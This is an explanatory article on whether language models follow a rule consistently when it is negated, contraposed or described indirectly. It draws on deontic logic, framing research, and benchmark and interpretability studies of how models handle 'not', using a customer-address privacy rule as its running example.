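# Whether learned values generalize across logically equivalent phrasings of the same rule

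## What counts as the same rule in different words?

Developers try to give language models values as well as knowledge, such as keeping confidences or refusing to help with dangerous projects. They mostly put these values into sentences. A model spec, which some developers call a constitution, is a developer's written account of how its model should behave. The developer can train the model on the spec itself or on conversations written to fit it. Each rule in a spec can be worded in many ways, but training covers only some of them. Learned values generalize across logically equivalent phrasings if a model that has learned a rule in one wording also follows it when someone negates the sentence, turns it around, or describes a situation the rule covers without mentioning the rule.

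Counting failures of this kind first requires knowing which rewordings leave a rule unchanged. Logic settles most cases but leaves a few in dispute, and ordinary English adds several more.

A shop that uses a language model to answer its phone and email might want the model to follow the rule, "Do not share a customer's address unless the customer has agreed." The rule can reach the model in three ways. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, which may include the rule in privacy policies and staff handbooks. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts or conversations. For example, the shop's supplier might write a few hundred exchanges in which an assistant declines to read out an address. Prompting puts the rule in the text the model reads while answering,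 without changing the model itself. The rule is then "in context", and the model has it only as long as that text is there. If the rule appeared only in pretraining or fine-tuning, the model has to apply it without seeing it in the prompt, which researchers call out-of-context reasoning.

A tester can also choose between asking the model to state the rule, asking it to judge whether a clerk who read out an address did right, and letting it act, with the customer file open and a caller asking for the address. A model might recite the rule perfectly and then hand over the address. So a result about fine-tuned models that state a rule is at best indirect evidence about prompted models that act on one.

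### The rule and its near relatives

An equivalent wording permits and forbids exactly the same acts as the original rule. An entailed statement follows from the rule but doesn't imply it. A decoy resembles the rule but has a different meaning. Testers need decoys because a model that treated every sentence containing "customer", "address" and "agreed" as the same rule would pass any test built only from equivalent wordings.

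| Form | Wording | Relation to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | It is forbidden to share a customer's address unless the customer has agreed. | Equivalent |
| Duty to withhold | You must withhold a customer's address unless the customer has agreed. | Equivalent |
| Denial of permission | You are not permitted to share a customer's address unless the customer has agreed. | Equivalent |
| Conditional | If the customer has not agreed, you are not permitted to share the address. | Equivalent |
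| Contrapositive | If you may share the address, the customer has agreed. | Equivalent, if the rule has no unstated exceptions |
| Denial of a duty to share | If the customer has not agreed, you are not required to share the address. | Entailed |
| Indirect case | Ada Rossi, a customer, has told the shop to keep her details to itself. A caller wants to send her flowers and asks for her street. (Right response: decline.) | Entailed, given the facts |
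| Converse (decoy) | If the customer has agreed, you may share the address. | Not equivalent |
| Duty to share (decoy) | If the customer has agreed, you must share the address. | Not equivalent |

Two facts matter in every case, whether the customer has agreed and whether sharing is permitted, and they combine in four ways. The rule, stated as a conditional, excludes only the combination in which sharing is permitted but the customer has not agreed. Its contrapositive excludes the same combination, so the two count as equivalent. The converse instead excludes the combination in which the customer has agreed but sharing is not permitted. Suppose the shop has a second rule against giving out the address of anyone under eighteen, and a sixteen-year-old customer agrees to let a magazine have hers. Refusing the magazine is consistent with the original rule but not with the converse.

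Ordinary English doesn't always separate a rule from its converse. Someone who says "unless the customer has agreed" often means that agreement is enough, and listeners often take it that way. A model that shares an address once the customer agrees has therefore made no obvious mistake. The converse is a fair decoy only where something else, such as the rule about minors, plainly forbids sharing.

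"Not required to share" is much weaker than "not permitted to share", though the two sound similar. A clerk who had learned only the first rule could, without breaking it, give Ada Rossi's street to any caller who asked.

### Obligatory, forbidden, not permitted

The first three rows of the table depend on deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. The traditional scheme in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) starts from "it is obligatory that p", written OB p, and defines the other notions from it, with ¬ for "not":

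- p is permissible (PE p) when ¬p is not obligatory: ¬OB ¬p.
- p is impermissible, or forbidden (IM p), when ¬p is obligatory: OB ¬p.
- p is omissible (OM p) when p is not obligatory: ¬OB p.
- p is optional (OP p) when neither p nor ¬p is obligatory.

The standard equivalences are OB p = IM ¬p = ¬PE ¬p. An act is obligatory when omitting it is forbidden, or equivalently, when omitting it is not permitted. If p is "the address stays withheld", then "withholding the address is obligatory", "sharing it is forbidden" and "sharing it is not permitted" are equivalent. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) gives everyday pairs of the same kind, such as "You are not permitted to litter" and "It is mandatory not to litter".

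Logicians imagine every way the world could go and call a world acceptable if everyone in it meets every obligation. An act is obligatory if it happens in all acceptable worlds, permissible if it happens in at least one, and forbidden if it happens in none. If withholding something means not sharing it, then "withholding is obligatory", "sharing is forbidden" and "sharing is not permissible" are the same rule, because each means that no acceptable world contains sharing.

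In the derivation, expanding ¬PE ¬p by the definitions gives OB ¬¬p, an obligation with a double negation inside. The definitions alone do not allow replacing ¬¬p with p within the scope of "obligatory", so reaching OB p requires an additional rule that if two propositions are provably equivalent, one is obligatory exactly when the other is. All rewording of duties depends on this rule, and some logicians reject it. They hold that deontic terms are hyperintensional, meaning that swapping logical equivalents can change whether a sentence is true. On their view, a duty to withhold the address differs from a duty to either withhold it and lock the filing cabinet or withhold it and leave the cabinet unlocked, even though one is fulfilled whenever the other is. The philosopher Kit Fine has built a semantics for commands in which the two differ because different actions comply with each. The dispute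 has little bearing on the rows marked equivalent in the table, because none of them introduces new subject matter as the cabinet example does.

Rules are harder to compare in everyday vocabulary, because "must" and "ought" are not interchangeable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Although you can skip the meeting, you ought to attend", which makes sense as advice. If "ought" expressed obligation in the defined sense, the advice would contradict itself by making attendance both obligatory and not obligatory. So "you should not share the address" may be weaker than "you must not share the address", and a model that treats the first as strong advice and the second as an order has interpreted the English correctly.

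"You may not share the address" usually forbids sharing, but it can also mean that the clerk is free not to share it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) marks the same difference with brackets: "You can [not go]" leaves going optional, while "You cannot go" rules it out. The table uses "not permitted" to avoid this ambiguity. Rewording "do not share the address" as "see to it that nobody shares the address" also changes the rule. On most accounts of agency, the second version is strictly stronger because it also obliges the clerk to stop colleagues from sharing it, perhaps by locking the file away.

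Even "not permitted" and "forbidden" can differ in meaning. In a rulebook that lists explicit permissions and prohibitions, some acts appear on neither list. A website's storage of people's search data may have been such a case before legislators addressed it. Standard deontic logic doesn't allow this gap, since it classifies every act as obligatory, optional or forbidden. A model spec is also a rulebook, so the fact that it never permits an act doesn't establish that it forbids the act.

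### Why "should" and "should not" can both get a "no"

Two statements are contraries if they cannot both be true but can both be false, and contradictories if exactly one of them must be true. "The wall is white" and "the wall is black" are contraries, since the wall may be grey. Logicians arrange the deontic terms in a square that shows these relations. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Long descriptions for some figures in Deontic Logic*, obligatory and impermissible are contraries, whereas obligatory and omissible are contradictories, as are impermissible and permissible.

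"Should" and "should not" behave like "obligatory" and "impermissible". Suppose an adult customer has agreed to let a shop pass on her address, no other rule applies, and a neighbour asks the clerk for it. The answer to both "Should the clerk share it?" and "Should the clerk not share it?" is no, because sharing is optional: nothing requires it, and the customer has agreed to it. But if the questions are "Is the clerk permitted to share it?" and "Is the clerk forbidden to share it?", the answer to exactly one of them is yes.

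Answering "yes" to both "should" questions is harder to excuse. Standard deontic logic rules out having a duty to do something and a duty not to do it. Many logicians reasonably find this too strict, because a person who promises one friend to meet Jones and another friend not to seems to have both duties. But a clerk who affirms both duties for an ordinary address request, with no conflicting promises, has probably lost track of the question.

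In speech, people also tend to hear a plain denial as the stronger contrary. "I don't want to go" normally conveys "I want not to go", though it is literally compatible with indifference. Likewise, "I don't think you should share it" usually comes across as advice against sharing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on negation describes this strengthening as a widespread tendency and cites Bernard Bosanquet's remark on it from 1888. So when a model answers "no" to "Should the clerk share it?", the answer may mean either that the clerk has no duty to share it or that the clerk has a duty to withhold it. Anyone who tests moral verdicts by changing "should" to "should not" in a question has to allow for both readings or ask about "permitted" and "forbidden" instead.

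### Turning a conditional round

Contraposing a conditional means swapping its two halves and negating both, so "if A, then B" becomes "if not B, then not A". The two forms are equivalent under the oldest analysis of "if", which goes back to Philo of Megara and which modern textbooks call the material conditional. On that analysis, both are false only when A is true and B is false.

Several rival analyses give up contraposition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* covers a number of them. In one, from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, a conditional works like a bet. Someone who bets that a card is a king if it is a club neither wins nor loses when a heart turns up, because the bet is void. In the shop example, Ada Rossi has not agreed, and sharing her address is not permitted. "If the customer has not agreed, you are not permitted to share" is therefore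 true, but "If you may share, the customer has agreed" is void, since its first half is false. Both sentences are false in the same single case, but they are true in different cases.

A more practical failure of contraposition comes from rules with exceptions. Computer scientists write such rules as defaults, which are conclusions that hold until an exception turns up. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) uses the stock example that birds normally fly, unless they are penguins. Suppose the shop's rule is a default: normally, if the customer has not agreed, sharing is not permitted, but a court can order it. In an invented group of 1,000 customers, 5 have agreed, and sharing is permitted for all 5. Of the 995 who have not agreed, 20 are the subject of a court order, so sharing is permitted for them as well. The default holds for the other 975, or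 98 percent of the 995. Its contrapositive would be "normally, if sharing is permitted, the customer has agreed", but only 5 of the 25 customers for whom sharing is permitted have agreed. A model that has learned the default well should therefore reject the contrapositive.

In *The Logic of Conditionals*, the philosopher Ernest Adams (1965) offers a test for when such steps are safe. He says classical logic can be trusted with conditionals except where learning the "if" part of the conclusion would make someone withdraw a premise. Here the conclusion begins "if you may share the address". If a clerk who knows about court orders learns that sharing a certain address is permitted, they would suspect an exception and stop relying on the default, so the step fails the test. A clerk whose rule has no exceptions would keep the premise and infer that the customer agreed.

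People also reason this way outside law. *RULEBREAKERS* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2025) adapts an example from the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird with two premises, "If Anne is in Sweden, then she is not in Stockholm" and "Anne is in Stockholm". In formal logic, it follows that Anne is not in Sweden. In the psychological experiments the paper reviews, participants typically declined to draw conclusions of this sort, because they knew that Stockholm is in Sweden and saw that the premises conflicted.

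Logicians have not settled whether contraposition holds for rules with exceptions. Crupi, Dalmonte and Iacona (2025) observe that mainstream work on reasoning with exceptions rarely mentions contraposition, and they argue that nobody has given a fully compelling reason for leaving it out. A simple precaution when testing trained rules is to write the exceptions into the condition. "Do not share a customer's address unless the customer has agreed or a court has ordered it" has a contrapositive that holds without "normally": if you may share the address, then the customer has agreed or a court has ordered it.

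The position of the duty inside the sentence matters as well. "If the address has leaked, you must write to the customer" looks much like "It must be that, if the address has leaked, you write to the customer". A puzzle that Roderick Chisholm published in 1963 separates them, and it moves easily into the shop:

1. The clerk ought to withhold the address.
2. It ought to be that, if the clerk withholds it, no letter of apology goes out.
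3. If the clerk does not withhold it, a letter ought to go out.
4. The clerk does not withhold it.

All four lines could be true together, and none follows from the others. Yet in standard deontic logic, lines 1 and 2 yield a duty to send no letter, while lines 3 and 4 yield a duty to send one. Rewriting line 3 in the form of line 2, with the duty on the outside, removes the contradiction, but the rewritten line then follows from line 1 alone. This is because the clerk withholds the address in every acceptable world, so any statement beginning "if the clerk does not withhold it" is trivially true there. Nearly all deontic logicians now accept that the standard system cannot represent line 3 faithfully, though they disagree about how to fix it. Gupta and colleagues translate both positions of the duty into the same programming constraint, and attribute the remaining difference to which world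 one checks to see whether the condition holds. The equivalent wordings in the table avoid the problem because they never move "must" or "permitted" across the "if".

Contraposing a conditional is also different from reversing a sentence of the form "A is B". "The customer at 12 Mill Lane is Ada Rossi" states an identity, so "Ada Rossi is the customer at 12 Mill Lane" must also be true, with no negation needed. Swapping A and B in "if A, then B" gives the converse, which does not follow. The swap also fails for some sentences with "is", since a trumpet is a brass instrument but a brass instrument need not be a trumpet. Researchers have found that models trained on "A is B" often cannot produce A when asked about B, a failure known as the reversal curse. This failure to recall a name from the other half of an identity suggests that models may also fail on contraposed rules, but it does not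 show that they do, because contraposition requires two negations and an inference.

### Where "or" separates logic from usage

Under the principle of inheritance in standard deontic logic, if an act is obligatory, so is everything that follows logically from it. Many claims that one rule entails another rely on this principle. In 1941 Alf Ross pointed out an awkward consequence. Because "mailed" logically implies "mailed or burned", "It is obligatory that the letter is mailed" entails "It is obligatory that the letter is mailed or the letter is burned". Someone who burns the letter could then claim to have done something required. In the shop, a duty to withhold the address would entail a duty to withhold it or post it online.

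Dagfinn Føllesdal and Risto Hilpinen keep the inheritance principle and attribute Ross's paradox to an elementary confusion. Hector-Neri Castañeda argues that "John must mail or burn the letter" sounds wrong without being false, because nobody who knows that John must mail it would say only that. Others, including Frank Jackson, Lou Goble and Sven Ove Hansson, drop inheritance and build weaker logics. The equivalences between "obligatory", "forbidden" and "not permitted" hold without inheritance, so Ross's case casts doubt only on the label "entailed". If a model that has learned to withhold addresses denies that it must "withhold them or post them online", the denial is not evidence that it failed to learn the rule.

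Permission produces the opposite mismatch from Ross's puzzle, in which people resist an inference that the logic supports. Nearly everyone takes "You may eat an apple or a banana" to mean that an apple is allowed and so is a banana. Standard deontic logic does not support that inference, because "A or B" is permissible if at least one acceptable world contains either A or B, and that world might contain only bananas. Ozeki and colleagues present this puzzle, known as free-choice permission and usually credited to Hans Kamp, alongside Ross's.

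Because of free choice, people can understand logically equivalent sentences differently. By the definitions above, "You may give the address to the courier or the bank" is equivalent in standard deontic logic to "You are not required to withhold the address from both the courier and the bank". A clerk who hears the first sentence will feel free to tell either, but one who hears the second knows only that some disclosure is allowed and ought to ask which. A tester who generates rewordings mechanically from formulas would mark the second clerk's caution as an inconsistency.

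### What a choice of wording gives away

The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie have argued that giving different answers to two equivalent wordings need not be a mistake, even when the wordings contain no exceptions or "or" to complicate the comparison. Their argument concerns framing, the finding that people choose differently when the same facts are put in different words. Patients are readier to accept a treatment with "an 80% survival rate" than one with "a 20% mortality rate", and people rate ground beef more highly as "75% lean" than as "25% fat". People who respond this way are usually considered irrational.

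Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, reply that logical equivalence is the wrong standard. They call two wordings information equivalent when a listener can infer nothing relevant to the listener's decision from which one the speaker used. Speakers do not choose wordings at random. Suppose they always say either "A" or "B", and say "A" more often when some background condition C, which matters to the decision, holds. By Bayes' theorem, hearing "A" then raises the probability of C and hearing "B" lowers it, even though A and B are true in exactly the same circumstances.

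A listener can learn more from one of two equivalent statements than from the other, because the listener also knows which one the speaker said. In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie grant that if A and B are equivalent, whatever follows from A also follows from B. But they point out that the speaker's having said "A" is not equivalent to the speaker's having said "B". This applies in experiments too, since an experimenter can't convey a proposition without choosing words for it.

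There is experimental evidence that speakers leak information through their choice between equivalent descriptions. Participants rolled a die six times and described the result. Some had a die with five white sides and one black, and others had one with five black sides and one white. The experimenters had secretly weighted the dice. When black and white each came up three times, 83 percent of participants said that the die "came up black three out of six times" if black was the rare colour, but only 36 percent did if it was the common one. People tend to mention the colour that came up more often than they expected. If a listener initially thinks the two dice equally likely, hearing the result described in terms of black should raise their estimate that black was the rare colour to 83/(83 + 36), or about 70 percent. Hearing it described in terms of white should lower the estimate to about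 21 percent, assuming all the remaining participants described it that way.

Listeners pick up on such cues without trying. In one experiment, participants were given a full glass and an empty one, and asked to pour water between them and set down either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". They chose the glass that had started full more often when asked for "a half-empty cup". In another experiment, participants described a research team to a supervisor. They were much more likely to report the team's "success" rate, rather than the equivalent "failure" rate, when they had read that the team was impressive.

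The older explanation, that "lean" simply calls up pleasanter associations than "fat", still has defenders. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare the two accounts. Sher and McKenzie consider the evidence strong for descriptions of a single proportion, but they write "we do not know" about whether important information leaks in choices between a sure outcome and a gamble. One such choice is the problem in which a programme is described either as saving 200 of 600 people or as letting 400 of them die.

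The wording of a rule may also convey information about the circumstances behind it. "You may share an address only if the customer has agreed" suggests that the shop shares addresses fairly often, perhaps with couriers. "Never share an address unless the customer has agreed" suggests that something once went wrong. The two sentences forbid the same acts. But if a customer, asked about delivery, has said "sure, whatever you need", and a furniture maker wants her address to send a spare part, whether she has agreed is a matter of judgement. A careful clerk could reasonably read her remark more strictly under the second sentence than under the first. Ada Rossi, however, told the shop to keep her details to itself, so giving the caller her street would be wrong under either wording.

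A changed answer is good evidence of a fault only when the rule and the facts settle the case. Assigning the wordings at random does not remove this limit, because a model given one prompt has no information about the random assignment, and the wording appears to be someone's choice.

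## Can models apply a reworded rule when it is written in the prompt?

When a rule is in the prompt, a model doesn't have to remember it, only read it and work out what it implies. In-context performance is therefore the baseline for judging fine-tuning. If a model gets a contrapositive wrong even with the rule in the prompt, the same mistake after fine-tuning is poor evidence that the fine-tuning failed. If it makes the mistake only after fine-tuning, the problem is probably in how it learned or recalled the rule.

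Older and smaller models often mishandle negated and contraposed rules. Large models trained to write out their reasoning before answering make few mistakes when the prompt states the rules explicitly.

### From "must" to "may" and back

The benchmark by Ozeki and colleagues, the source of the littering example, has 640 problems with one premise and 480 with two. The one-premise problems follow eleven inference patterns, such as "You must do A, so you may do A". Some use everyday content, some contradict common sense and some contain made-up words. The researchers asked five models released in 2024 whether the conclusion followed.

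Without worked examples, scores on the one-premise problems ranged from 70 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, to 84 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o. With one worked example per pattern, GPT-4o's score rose to 97 percent, though Ozeki and colleagues suspect the model may simply have matched each problem to the example it resembled.

GPT-4o accepted the step from "must" to "may" only 57 percent of the time, but it always accepted the contrapositive, from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". Part of this inconsistency comes from the test itself, because some problems expressed permission as "You can choose to", which most English speakers would take to mean that the action is optional. In its written reasoning, GPT-4o interpreted "You can choose to take care of your health" this way.

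GPT-4o's results are harder to excuse on the step from "You are not permitted to" to "It is mandatory not to", since the two wordings are equivalent. GPT-4o accepted this step every time with everyday content, but 70 percent of the time with made-up words and 45 percent when the content contradicted common sense. Instructions to think step by step cut its overall score on this pattern from 72 to 32 percent.

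Some of the two-premise problems require the contrapositive. For example, all first-year students are required to submit assignments, and Mia is not required to, so Mia is not a first-year student. GPT-4o got 67 percent of these right when the rule began with "all" and 92 percent when it began "If Mia is a first-year student, then she must". With made-up words, the scores were 25 percent for "all" and 100 percent for "if". The inference is the same in both forms, so GPT-4o's accuracy depended on how the rule was worded. It made no mistakes in the forward direction, from being a first-year student to having to submit assignments.

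### Four cards

In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason published a puzzle whose solution depends on the contrapositive. Four cards each have a number on one side and a letter on the other, and the visible sides show a 7, an even number, a D and a d. The player must decide which cards to turn over to check the rule that an odd number always has an uppercase letter on its back. The answer is the 7, which might have a lowercase letter on its back, and the d, which might have an odd number. Nothing on the back of the other two could break the rule. Fewer than 10 percent of people choose exactly the 7 and the d, and a typical choice is the 7 and the D.

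To see why the d matters, a player has to realise that the rule implies its contrapositive, which is that a card with a lowercase letter cannot have an odd number on its back. The shop's address rule works the same way. A manager checking whether clerks followed it should look at the customers who have not agreed, and at the addresses clerks have shared, to see whether those customers agreed. People do better on versions like this, which involve duties, than on the version with numbers and letters. Psychologists still debate why, but one leading hypothesis is that people have specialised ways of reasoning about social rules.

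Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) wrote 160 card problems and tested nine open-weight models on them in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Half the problems used duties or prohibitions, and half used arbitrary rules about things like numbers and letters. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked both correct cards and no others. The table gives percentages for prompts without worked examples. Its last two columns show how often each model picked the card showing a possible breach, such as "entering" for "must not enter" or "not entering" for "must enter".

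| Model | Duties and prohibitions, fully correct | Arbitrary rules, fully correct | Picked the breach card, "must not" rules | Picked the breach card, "must" rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning) | 100.0 | 70.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3 32B (reasoning) | 98.8 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3 14B (reasoning) | 97.5 | 52.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5 | 38.8 | 92.5 | 75.0 |
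| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 67.5 | 40.0 | 92.5 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5 | 52.5 | 100.0 | 47.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 58.8 | 28.7 | 85.0 | 57.5 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 36.2 | 21.2 | 100.0 | 25.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.5 | 12.5 | 32.5 | 2.5 |

Every model did better on duties and prohibitions than on arbitrary rules, by 5 to 45 percentage points. This gap may come from the content of the rules rather than the word "must". The arbitrary rules pair unrelated things, while the duties concern people and actions, such as a guard who has to unlock a door.

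The last two columns show that, surprisingly, the weaker models did better on prohibitions than on positive duties. If the rule is "the visitor must not enter", the card to check reads "entering", which repeats the rule's own verb. If the rule is "the visitor must enter", the card to check shows a visitor who has not entered, and Llama 3.3 70B missed that card more than half the time. Psychologists use the term matching bias for people's tendency to pick the cards that a rule mentions and overlook any "not" in it. Matching gives the right answer for a prohibition. A model that relies on it would probably do worse if "must not enter" were reworded as "must stay outside", because the card to check would no longer match the rule. Abe and colleagues did not test equivalent pairs like this.

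They also left out permissions. If the rule is "If the lamp is on, then the visitor is allowed to enter the room", no card can show a breach, so the right answer is to turn over no cards. So the scores don't show whether a model would mistake "not required to share" for "not permitted to share".

### Right answers without the rule

In an earlier study, *ROBUSTLR*, Sanyal, Liao and Ren (2022) fine-tuned models specifically to solve short deduction puzzles. Each puzzle contained statements such as "Charlie is tall" and "Erin is kind, if Charlie is tall", and the model had to label a further statement as true, false or unknown. The fine-tuned models solved new puzzles of the same form almost perfectly. When the researchers replaced each rule with its contrapositive, here "If Erin is not kind, then Charlie is not tall", performance dropped by about 20 percent. Different sizes of T5, a Google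 model, scored between 0.72 and 0.78, where 1 is perfect. Three computer science graduate students did only slightly better, scoring 0.81 on a sample of the same puzzles.

The models were much further behind the students on small edits that change the meaning. If the rule becomes "Erin is kind, if Charlie is tall and round", it no longer follows that Erin is kind, because nobody has said that Charlie is round. On edits like this, the students averaged 0.88 and the largest T5 model averaged 0.61. A model can therefore score well on equivalent wordings because it is not sensitive enough to wording.

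A more recent result looks better for contraposition, but it has this weakness. In *Less Is More for Multi-Step Logical Reasoning of LLM Generalisation*, Bao and Fu (2026) fine-tuned three small models (BERT, Qwen2-1.5B and TinyLlama) on puzzles with a chain of rules. In their example, Anne is green or blue, anyone green or blue is cold, anyone cold is rough, anyone rough is young, and anyone young is nice. The model has to say whether Anne is cold, rough, young and nice. Bao and Fu trained the models on 80 groups of puzzles and left out all the reworded versions.

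All three models scored 100 percent on both the original puzzles and versions with contraposed rules. Bao and Fu then combined two to five rewrites, such as contraposition, double negation and turning an "if" into an "or". BERT stayed at 100 percent and TinyLlama at 99 percent, but Qwen2 fell to 64.5 percent.

These scores show an ability to contrapose only if the models were using the rules, and two of Bao and Fu's other tests suggest they weren't. When the researchers deleted a rule the chain needed, BERT scored 29.5 percent and the other two models exactly 25 percent, though random guessing would score about 50 percent. When they added a fact that contradicted the chain's conclusions, all three models scored zero.

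A program that always printed "True" would produce nearly the same results. In Bao and Fu's example, "True" is the correct answer to all four original questions, and contraposing the rules doesn't change that. If the deleted rule were the one leading from cold to rough, only "Anne is cold" would still follow, and the program would get one answer in four right. After the contradiction, the benchmark counts "False" as correct for every question, so the program would get none right.

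The contradiction test is the weaker evidence, since in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so "True" is a defensible answer. The deletion test doesn't have this problem. Bao and Fu conclude that the models had learned to complete a familiar chain of inference without checking that each step was there. If so, their perfect scores on contraposed rules are little evidence that they understood those rules. Qwen2's lower score on combined rewrites doesn't fit a model that always answers "True", but unfamiliar text may have disrupted the habit without the model doing any logical reasoning.

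### What happens to "not" inside a model

Contraposing a rule usually adds negations, and models have trouble with negation even in simple questions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly and added "not", "never" or a similar expression. For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", and any other city would be a good answer. Across factual questions, logic puzzles and questions about pictures, eight models repeated their original answer in 37 to 71 percent of cases. The rate was 40 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 52 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The open models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident of it.

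Yoon and colleagues checked that the questions were grammatical and unambiguous. But people rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a person might assume the "not" was a typing error and answer "Madrid". A "not" is much less surprising in a rule, so these rates may overstate how often models would overlook it there.

To explain such failures, researchers have traced what happens inside open-weight models. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information between word positions, and then a feed-forward network processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word.

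*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models on unfinished sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", checking whether they gave a higher probability to a right answer, such as "mammal", than to a wrong one, such as "frog". Without the "not", the models gave the right answer a higher probability in 92 to 97 percent of cases. With it, they did so in only 45 to 58 percent. The "not" still shifted the odds in the right direction at least 95 percent of the time, but often too weakly to change the answer.

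In Llama 3.1 8B, the early layers copy information about "not" to the position of the word it negates. Around layer 14, attention heads carry a representation of the whole negated phrase to the end of the sentence, where the model chooses its next word. Around layer 17, other heads, which Zhou and colleagues call shortcut heads, push the answer back towards words that usually go with the negated word, such as "frog" for "amphibian". When the researchers stopped attention in the later layers from bringing in information from earlier words, accuracy on negated sentences rose from 50.5 to 67.8 percent in Llama and from 45.2 to 65.9 percent in Mistral 7B.

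The shortcut seems to form early in pretraining. Zhou and colleagues tested copies of OLMo 2 saved at different points in training and found that accuracy on negated sentences fell sharply, then partly recovered.

The two groups disagree about how models get negated questions right. Zhou and colleagues found that models mainly construct a representation of what is left, such as "solid" for "not gas". The middle layers promoted words related to the negated phrase in more than 80 percent of their examples, while words from the original concept were suppressed in only a little over 30 percent. Yoon and colleagues give suppression a larger role. In their account, the model retrieves "Madrid" less strongly. Other components promote city names in general and a default city, such as Paris, in particular. In this account, the model never uses its knowledge that Madrid is Spain's capital to rule Madrid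 out.

Different question types may explain some of the disagreement, since "gas" has natural alternatives in "solid" and "liquid", but "Madrid" has no obvious opposite. If Yoon and colleagues are right, a model should do worse when its usual substitute is the answer it has to avoid. They found this in Gemma 3 12B, which changed its answer only 34 percent of the time in such cases, compared with 53 percent when its usual substitute was some other answer.

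Neither study tested rules of conduct, but both suggest that "withhold the address" could be easier for a model to apply than "do not share the address", because the positive wording names the right action, which the model would have to infer from the negative wording.

Training can reduce the problem. Yoon and colleagues measured how adding "not" changed Gemma 3 12B's preferences among possible answers, exaggerated that change, and trained the model to match the exaggerated preferences. They exaggerated the change more when the model's original answer was more confident. After training, the model changed its answer 97 percent of the time on the kind of question used in training, up from 58 percent, and 85 percent of the time on other kinds, up from 47 percent.

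Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers produced similar results, but largely by teaching the model a few stock replies. When a stock reply was the answer to avoid, the model did worse than before training. A developer who fine-tunes a model on negated rules could get high test scores in the same way, without the model learning what "not" means.

### Naming the forbidden word

A ban on a single word is about the simplest negative rule a prompt can contain. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 2,500 sentences to complete, such as "The capital of France is". The prompt required a one-word answer and banned the obvious one. Rana first measured P, the probability that the model would give that word if nothing banned it. Over 40,000 sampled answers, the chance of breaking the ban followed roughly this curve:

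chance of a violation = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76P))

This gives about 5 percent when the word is very unlikely to begin with, 17 percent when P is one half, and 45 percent when the word is almost certain. Individual sentences varied widely around the curve.

Rana found that when a model uses a word the prompt has banned, the usual reason is that the ban didn't lower the word's probability enough. Looking at the model's most likely answer to each sentence, Rana counted 624 failures. In 40 percent of them, the ban clearly lowered the word's probability but not by enough, and in about a third it had little effect. In the other 27 percent, the ban made the word more likely, as it also did in 13 percent of the successes. Those cases fit a popular explanation, which is that naming a word makes the model more likely to use it, much as people told not to think of an elephant think of one.

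Attention to the forbidden word didn't matter much either. The model attended more to that word than to "Do not" in 90 percent of failures and 93 percent of successes. Failures differed from successes in the last six layers, where the feed-forward networks pushed harder towards the forbidden word and attention pushed against it less.

Rana suggests banning a category, as in "Do not mention any cities", so that the prompt never names the word, but has not tested this. Results from the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using certain related words, suggest that leaving out the forbidden words can reduce compliance. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had models play it in Italian with 194 cards. Gemma 3 4B followed the rules in 34 percent of its descriptions with no ban and in 91 percent when the prompt listed the forbidden words, so for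 this model the benefit of listing them far outweighed any harm. When the researchers instead left the words out of the prompt and steered the model's internal activity away from them, compliance reached only 56 percent.

Taboo is also a fairer test than Rana's in one respect, because a player can describe a word in many ways. In Rana's test, a model that has to name the capital of France in one word without saying "Paris" has no good answer.

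### When models reason first

Candussio and colleagues also ran gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, with its reasoning switched on and off. It followed the rules on 97 percent of cards with reasoning and 72 percent of the same cards without it. With reasoning, it never used a forbidden word itself, and its only mistakes were using related forms of one. GPT-4o, by contrast, did worse on "not permitted" when it thought step by step. The models may differ because OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b to reason before answering, while GPT-4o was only following an instruction in the prompt.

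The strongest results on negated rules come from *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026). It tests whether a model can apply a stated meaning of "not", which can change the answer even when the rules stay the same. Suppose a shop's rota says that Ada works on Monday if Ben does not, and that Ben works on Monday if Ada does not. The rota allows two situations, one in which only Ada works and one in which only Ben does. If we ask whether Ada works on Monday, the answer is yes under a convention that accepts conclusions true in at least one situation, but no under one that requires them to be true in both. Under a third convention, which allows a statement to be neither true nor false, the answer is "undefined".

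Bao and colleagues generated 120 sets of rules and used logic software to work out the correct answers under four such conventions. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly when the prompt stated the convention. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 95 percent. In most of its mistakes, it correctly found that a statement was undefined but then reported it as false.

Three open-weight models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, scored 31 to 74 percent depending on the convention. Their answers also changed in more than half of the tests in which the researchers only shuffled the rules, although the order did not affect the correct answer.

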